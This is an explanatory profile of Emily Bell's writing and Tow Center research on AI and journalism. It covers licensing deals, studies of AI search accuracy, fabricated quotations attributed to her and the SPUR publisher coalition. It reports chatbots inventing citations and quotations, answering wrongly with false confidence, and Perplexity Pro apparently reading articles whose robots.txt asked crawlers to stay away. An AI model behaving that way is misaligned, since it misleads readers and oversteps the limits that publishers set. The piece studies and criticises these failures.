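Directors of British companies have a legal duty to promote the company's success, while academics are supposed to publish their findings, whoever they hurt. These duties could conflict if, for example, the Tow Center found that licensing deals were bad for journalism, or that a company paying GMG was misusing news. Bell may also know commercial terms she is not free to discuss. She and Taylor Owen had asked in 2017 about journalists who depend on platforms, and GMG's agreement with OpenAI raises a similar question about her own position.

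Bell has a conflict of interest, because her argument that AI companies should pay publishers and give them more control also serves GMG's commercial interest, but there are reasons not to make too much of it. Nothing in the trust's accounts or GMG's filings suggests that she stands to gain personally from the OpenAI agreement. She was calling for regulation of technology companies' power in 2014, seven years before she joined GMG's board, although she was already a Scott Trust director by then. Her time inside a publisher also gives her knowledge that most academics lack.

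Bell disclosed her board seat in her CJR column of 5 March 2026, where she named the Guardian as one of SPUR's members. She told readers that she was a former employee and now served as "a nonexecutive director of Guardian Media Group". The disclosure was appropriate, and more accurate than her university biography. But she didn't mention that GMG had a paid agreement with OpenAI, even though the column was about publishers' relations with AI companies.

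The omission is more noticeable because Bell used the same column to question whether the Washington Post and CBS News were suitable companies to set standards for AI, given that their owners' fortunes come partly from the AI economy. Their ties to the industry are much larger than GMG's, and an owner has far more power than one non-executive director. Still, a reader trying to judge her argument would have wanted to know about the OpenAI agreement, which she could have mentioned in one more sentence.

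## How AI entered Bell's work, 2016 to 2026

The Tow Center was publishing research on AI by January 2016, when newsrooms mainly used AI to produce routine stories. Andreas Graefe's guide to automated journalism for the centre described software that turned tables of figures into short reports on company earnings or sports results. The software let the Associated Press publish about ten times as many earnings stories as its reporters had written. It couldn't ask questions or explain why profits had fallen. It filled in templates that people had prepared, so its mistakes usually came from bad data.

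Generative AI programs such as ChatGPT compose text by predicting which words are likely to come next, so they can produce fluent false statements, known as hallucinations, even when working from accurate material. In February 2024 the Tow Center published a study by Felix Simon, who had interviewed 134 news workers. He found that publishers were mostly using AI to do existing tasks more efficiently, and concluded that it would probably make them more dependent on technology companies, an argument Bell had been making about social media for a decade.

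### The warning about ChatGPT

Bell's Guardian column on ChatGPT appeared in March 2023, three months after the program's release. She wrote that it could imitate human writing without any commitment to the truth, and predicted that it would be very useful to people who spread disinformation. She worried less about single fakes, which journalists can debunk quickly, than about a flood of false material that would confuse and exhaust readers. She wanted immediate regulation. Mathew Ingram quoted her phrase about a new "fake news frenzy" in *ChatGPT, artificial intelligence, and the news* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2023).

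Ingram's article, published a month later, gave good evidence for Bell's premise. A lawyer had asked ChatGPT for a list of academics accused of sexual harassment. It named Jonathan Turley, a law professor who said nobody had ever accused him of it, and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. When the Post asked Microsoft's Bing the same question, the chatbot repeated the claim and cited an article in which Turley had complained about it. Chatbots now often search the web before answering, which makes such inventions less common but has not ended them.

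Her prediction about volume was right. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, counted 49 sites made up largely of AI-written articles in May 2023 and more than 1,200 two years later. Whether these sites have confused or exhausted many readers is much harder to show. After the 2024 elections, Meta said that AI-made content accounted for less than 1% of the election-related misinformation its fact-checkers had rated. That figure does not suggest a frenzy, though Meta has an interest in a low number and fact-checkers see only a small part of what circulates.

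AI regulation has been uneven. Italy blocked ChatGPT for a few weeks in 2023 over privacy, and the European Union has since passed its AI Act. In the United States, the Biden administration was considering rules when Ingram wrote. By January 2026, Bell no longer thought it realistic to expect American regulators to make technology companies share their wealth with journalism.

Later in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, partly because AI systems might become too powerful to manage. Bell's published concerns about AI are accuracy, accountability, ownership and political power, rather than loss of human control.

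That summer she joined a committee that Reporters Without Borders had set up to write a charter on AI and journalism. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate, chaired it. WAN-IFRA (2023), the world association of news publishers, listed 31 members, including Bell and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to the Canadian Journalism Foundation's *The Paris Charter on AI and Journalism*, the committee finished with 32 members and Reporters Without Borders published the charter on 10 November 2023. MediaPost's *Reporters Without Borders Issues Charter On AI And Journalism* highlights several of its ten principles, including keeping people central to editorial decisions, helping the public tell authentic material from synthetic, and defending journalism's viability in negotiations with technology companies. Another principle makes news outlets responsible for everything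 they publish, whatever software they used. It isn't clear which parts, if any, Bell drafted.

### Testing AI search tools

The centre's best-known AI study is *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, which Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar published in CJR in March 2025. News stories sometimes wrongly credit it to Bell. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and gave an excerpt from each article to eight AI search tools, for a total of 1,600 queries. They asked each tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search would return the original article within the first three results.

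The tools got more than 60% of the answers wrong. Perplexity did best, with 37% wrong, while ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles and Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was wrong 94% of the time. Of Grok 3's 200 citations, 154 led to error pages. Only 15 of ChatGPT's 200 answers expressed any doubt, and it never declined to answer, whereas Microsoft's Copilot declined more questions than it answered. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok got more answers right than the free ones, but they also got more wrong, because they declined to answer less often.

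Two of the findings matter for publishers deciding whether to block AI companies or sign with them. A publisher can post a file called robots.txt that asks automated programs to stay away from its site, but compliance is voluntary. Perplexity Pro correctly identified nearly a third of 90 excerpts from articles it should not have been able to read, though it may have found some of them quoted elsewhere. Signing a licensing deal did not guarantee accuracy. The San Francisco Chronicle's owner, Hearst, had a deal with OpenAI, yet ChatGPT identified only one of the paper's ten excerpts and did not link to the article.

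Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar ran each query only once, and few people ask a chatbot to trace a paragraph to its source. Companies have since replaced all the models the pair tested. In a larger test from mid-2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists in 18 countries assess about 3,000 answers to questions about the news. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers and a serious sourcing problem in 31%. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant problems had fallen from 51% to 37% in about six months. But NewsGuard, which tested how often chatbots repeated false claims about the news, found that the rate rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later, largely because the chatbots had stopped declining to answer.

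In March 2026 Bell wrote that the citation problem was "not only not improving" but spreading through journalism and academic work. She gave no figures. She may be right that more false citations are in circulation, because far more people now use these tools. But the evidence does not establish that the tools still make mistakes as often as they did, and the BBC's results suggest that they make them less often.

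### Quotations she never gave

By then Bell had her own reasons to worry about false citations. In October 2025 the Tow Center set up an AI agent to sort through online mentions of its research. Within a week, Musk launched Grokipedia, an AI-written rival to Wikipedia, and the agent began to report articles in which Bell commented on it. Dhrumil Mehta and C.J. Robinson described this in Columbia Journalism Review's *When the Pink-Slime Researchers Become the Pink Slime* (2025). "Pink slime" means low-grade sites that pose as news outlets.

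The site Berawang News had quoted a "Dr. Emily Bell" on AI and accountability. The quotation was invented, and Bell doesn't have a PhD. The site had also used the identity of a real journalist, John Anderson, for the byline. Leravi and the Indian Defense Review, once an academic journal's website, published other invented quotations attributed to "Dr. Bell". Mehta and Robinson had no reason to think that many people read these sites. But the quotations were bland and roughly in line with Bell's real views, so a hurried reporter could easily repeat one.

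The next case involved a much more senior journalist, Peter Vandermeersch. He had edited NRC, a leading Dutch newspaper, and run the Irish division of Mediahuis, a European publisher that then made him its fellow in journalism and society. In a newsletter post about CJR's special issue on the future of news, introduced in *Future Forecasting* (2025), he quoted eight people, including Bell, none of whom appeared in the issue. Menno van den Bos, a Dutch freelancer, suspected that some of the quotations were false and contacted CJR. He also went through the rest of the newsletter and found fabricated quotations in 15 of its 53 posts.

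Bell wrote in *Did I Really Say That?* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) that she had spent some time trying to find out whether she had ever made a remark about "immersive knowledge". Google's AI summary led her to a speech in which someone else had quoted her on a different subject.

Vandermeersch said he had used AI tools to summarise reports and had then written from the summaries, trusting them to be accurate. He said he had "wrongly put words into people's mouths" when he should have presented the words as paraphrase, and that in some cases they were his own interpretation of what people had said. He called this careless and wrong. Mediahuis suspended him.

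Bell was not satisfied with the apology. She pointed out that the words could not have been a paraphrase, because there was no original statement to paraphrase. She thought a journalist who blames a chatbot is avoiding responsibility. She also blamed publishers for accepting technology companies' offers of "help" too readily. She cited Fintan O'Toole of the Irish Times, who suspected that his former colleague Vandermeersch's interest in AI had to do with cutting jobs.

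She ended by arguing that accountability for attributing false views to people, always thin, was "now largely illusory". Her argument fits Berawang News, where nobody has a reputation to lose, much better than it fits Vandermeersch. He was held to account under his own name when a reporter checked his work, he admitted what he had done and his employer suspended him. Bell also mentioned a class action that the journalist Julia Angwin was bringing against the writing-software company Grammarly for using journalists' names to suggest that they were helping to edit users' work. If it succeeds, companies at least will have a financial reason to stop using people's names this way.

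### What AI companies owe the press

Bell's two essays on AI and politics in early 2026 grew out of her long-running argument with technology platforms. In *Are Tech Companies Allies or Threats to Press Freedom?*, published in Columbia Journalism Review on 8 January, she accepted that publishers were right to seek payment for their work. But she thought it was more important for them to demand that technology companies support a free press and protect journalists when governments put pressure on them.

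Bell had been at a conference at Ditchley, an English country house, the month before, when the European Union fined Musk's social network X €120m for breaking its transparency rules. The US government attacked the fine, and within hours delegates learned that it would also deny certain work visas to people who had worked in fact-checking or content moderation. Donald Trump was suing the BBC over a misleading edit, and Bell asked what would happen if he went further and declared foreign media a threat to national security. Apple and Google might then be asked to remove the BBC's apps from their stores worldwide. She doubted that companies with large government contracts would refuse.

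This hypothetical had a precedent in 2021, when Apple and Google removed a voting app made by allies of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny after pressure from Moscow. Bell also pointed to Palantir, which sells data software to the American immigration authorities and was presenting publishers such as Axel Springer, Ringier and Fox News as partners. The software that helps agents find people to deport could also track journalists reporting on the raids.

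Bell gave the technology companies credit for some of their work, including Microsoft's backing of a legal support scheme for journalists and Google's funding of news projects. She wanted the companies to commit publicly to a free press. If they would not, she wanted journalism to end its dependence on them as fast as it could. She did not say how a publisher could hold a company to such a commitment, or what a newsroom would use instead.

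Two months later, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, refused to meet Pentagon demands about using its technology for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Trump denounced the company, and the Pentagon designated it a "supply chain risk". Bell discussed the dispute in her March column about the SPUR alliance. She took it as evidence that very powerful technology companies and an authoritarian government together endanger democracy and journalism.

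The dispute also complicates her January request. An AI company did resist its government, which punished it. A publisher that depends on such a company could suffer even if the company behaves well, so her case for independence is stronger than her case for promises.

The column has one weak piece of evidence. According to press reports, the US military had used Claude extensively in attacks on Iran. Bell asked Claude whether this was true, and it answered no, while Google's AI summary gave the opposite answer. A chatbot has no record of how other customers use it, so Claude's denial is better evidence that chatbots are unreliable than that Anthropic was hiding something.

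### SPUR's first year

Bell liked SPUR partly because newspapers as far apart politically as the Guardian and the Telegraph had agreed to work together. The other founders were the BBC, the Financial Times and Sky News. All five wanted easier licensing and rules for responsible AI use, and they hoped to recruit publishers worldwide.

News organisations have joined SPUR quickly. Mediahuis, Vandermeersch's employer, was an early recruit. The Associated Press followed in July, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Should the Press 'Run Toward' AI?* (2026). *NYT, Economist among publishers joining coalition to curb unpaid AI use* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, calls the AP a founding member, but Bell's list from March doesn't include it. More than 40 publishers joined on 12 October, including the New York Times, Agence France-Presse and The Economist, which took the total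 above 80 in more than 20 countries. Blog Preston, a local news site in the north of England, also joined, according to Granger's *AI doesn't adhere to borders* (2026). In November the owner of the Daily Mail took a seat on the board, and Owen's *Daily Mail joins the coalition of publishers taking on AI news scrapers* (2026) noted that people were calling SPUR the "NATO of news". A year earlier, delegates at Ditchley had discussed whether the industry needed a "NATO for news".

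The publishers have good reason to hurry. Google search sent 33% fewer visits to a sample of more than 2,500 websites in November 2025 than a year earlier, according to figures cited in The Straits Times. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, found that only a third of people who see AI-generated search answers say they consistently click through to the sources.

SPUR's main product so far is its Content Telemetry Standard, which it released at the start of October. At present a publisher can see that a program has visited its site but usually can't tell what happened to the article afterwards. *SPUR Coalition unveils new Content Telemetry Standard* (Granger, 2026) described a common system in which AI companies would record when they retrieve an article, cite it or use it as evidence. A publisher could then charge for each use, or check that a customer was following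 its licence.

The system depends on AI companies agreeing to keep the records. SPUR has invited large technology companies to join an advisory board, according to *SPUR releases AI content tracking standard, invites tech firms to advisory board* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). They have little incentive to accept while they can get the same articles more easily without a licence. Alex Springer told the trade publication Digiday that companies can fetch articles quickly with free credits from scraping services, whereas negotiating permission takes much longer.

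SPUR has less bargaining power than its nickname suggests. The Reuters Institute explains that it doesn't negotiate licences for its members, who remain free to make their own deals, as Guardian Media Group had already done with OpenAI. Danish publishers have gone further, with almost the entire national news industry bargaining through one organisation. So far, this has stopped AI companies from making separate deals with Danish publishers, but it hasn't made the companies pay. No Danish outlet has signed separately with OpenAI, but the organisation has no deal with OpenAI either, and in February 2026 it announced that it was suing the company.

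In March, Bell suggested that SPUR, a coalition of publishers, might need to distinguish members committed to protecting journalism from those allied with what she called "techno-authoritarianism". SPUR has since admitted Ringier, the Swiss group she had named in January in connection with Palantir. The coalition needs many members to influence AI companies, so it will find it hard to turn publishers away because of their other business relationships.

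### The case for embracing AI

Tom Rosenstiel, who co-wrote a standard textbook on journalism's principles, thinks the press should "run toward" AI. In August 2026, Jem Bartholomew set out the argument of his new book, *The Next Journalism*, in Columbia Journalism Review, and used SPUR and Bell's column about it as an example of a warier approach.

Rosenstiel wants newsrooms to combine public data about a community into a constantly updated "Civic Internet" that residents could question, perhaps through a chatbot. AI could also check whether reporters were neglecting some neighbourhoods, or pick out politicians' claims for people to fact-check. He does not want it to write stories. He accepts that hallucination and bias are problems but says the models keep improving. He argues that if serious journalists stay away, people without their standards will provide the service instead.

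Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Bartholomew that AI was acceptable for administration but not for producing journalism. States such as Russia now try to plant propaganda where AI models will absorb it, and models have political biases that are hard to trace. She also asked what would distinguish a news organisation from anybody else with a chatbot.

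Rosenstiel's argument is stronger for tasks where a journalist checks the results. Bell's own centre uses AI much as he recommends. Its agent found the false Grokipedia quotations, and in November 2025 its researchers published *Toward AI-Powered Source Audits*. A chatbot that answers residents directly is riskier, because nobody checks each answer before a resident acts on it. It should still make fewer mistakes with a newsroom's own verified data than the search tools of 2025 made with the whole web.

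His argument is less convincing on Bell's other concern. Few local newsrooms could build their own model, so most would rent one from a company that can change its price, its terms or its political loyalties. Better models would not reduce that risk, and publishers have already had a similar experience with Facebook.

### Journalism 2050

Bell presents the Tow Center's podcast *Journalism 2050* with Heather Chaplin, who directs the Journalism + Design Lab at the New School in New York. They ask guests when journalism could have taken a different course and what it should do now. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a charity that specialises in AI, supports the podcast. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Introducing the Journalism 2050 Podcast* (2025), Bell wrote of the "forced march of artificial intelligence" and argued that journalism's future can't depend on particular technologies or platforms.

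AI is only one of the podcast's subjects. Ben Smith, the editor of the news site Semafor, discussed how AI had become the latest cause for technology evangelists. Natalia Antelava, who co-founded Coda Story to report on threats to democracy, talked about the years when news organisations trusted Google and Facebook. "We got into bed with the wrong guys," she said. Other guests described working models, such as Outlier Media, which began by answering Detroit residents' questions about property by text message.

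The podcast returned in September 2026 after a summer break, according to Columbia Journalism Review's list of episodes. In October, Bell and Chaplin discussed The Atlas, a monthly newspaper published as a PDF that tries to avoid the big technology companies entirely. Their 5 November episode was about Kalshi and Polymarket, companies that let people bet on the news and, in the hosts' view, are reshaping journalism to suit their business.
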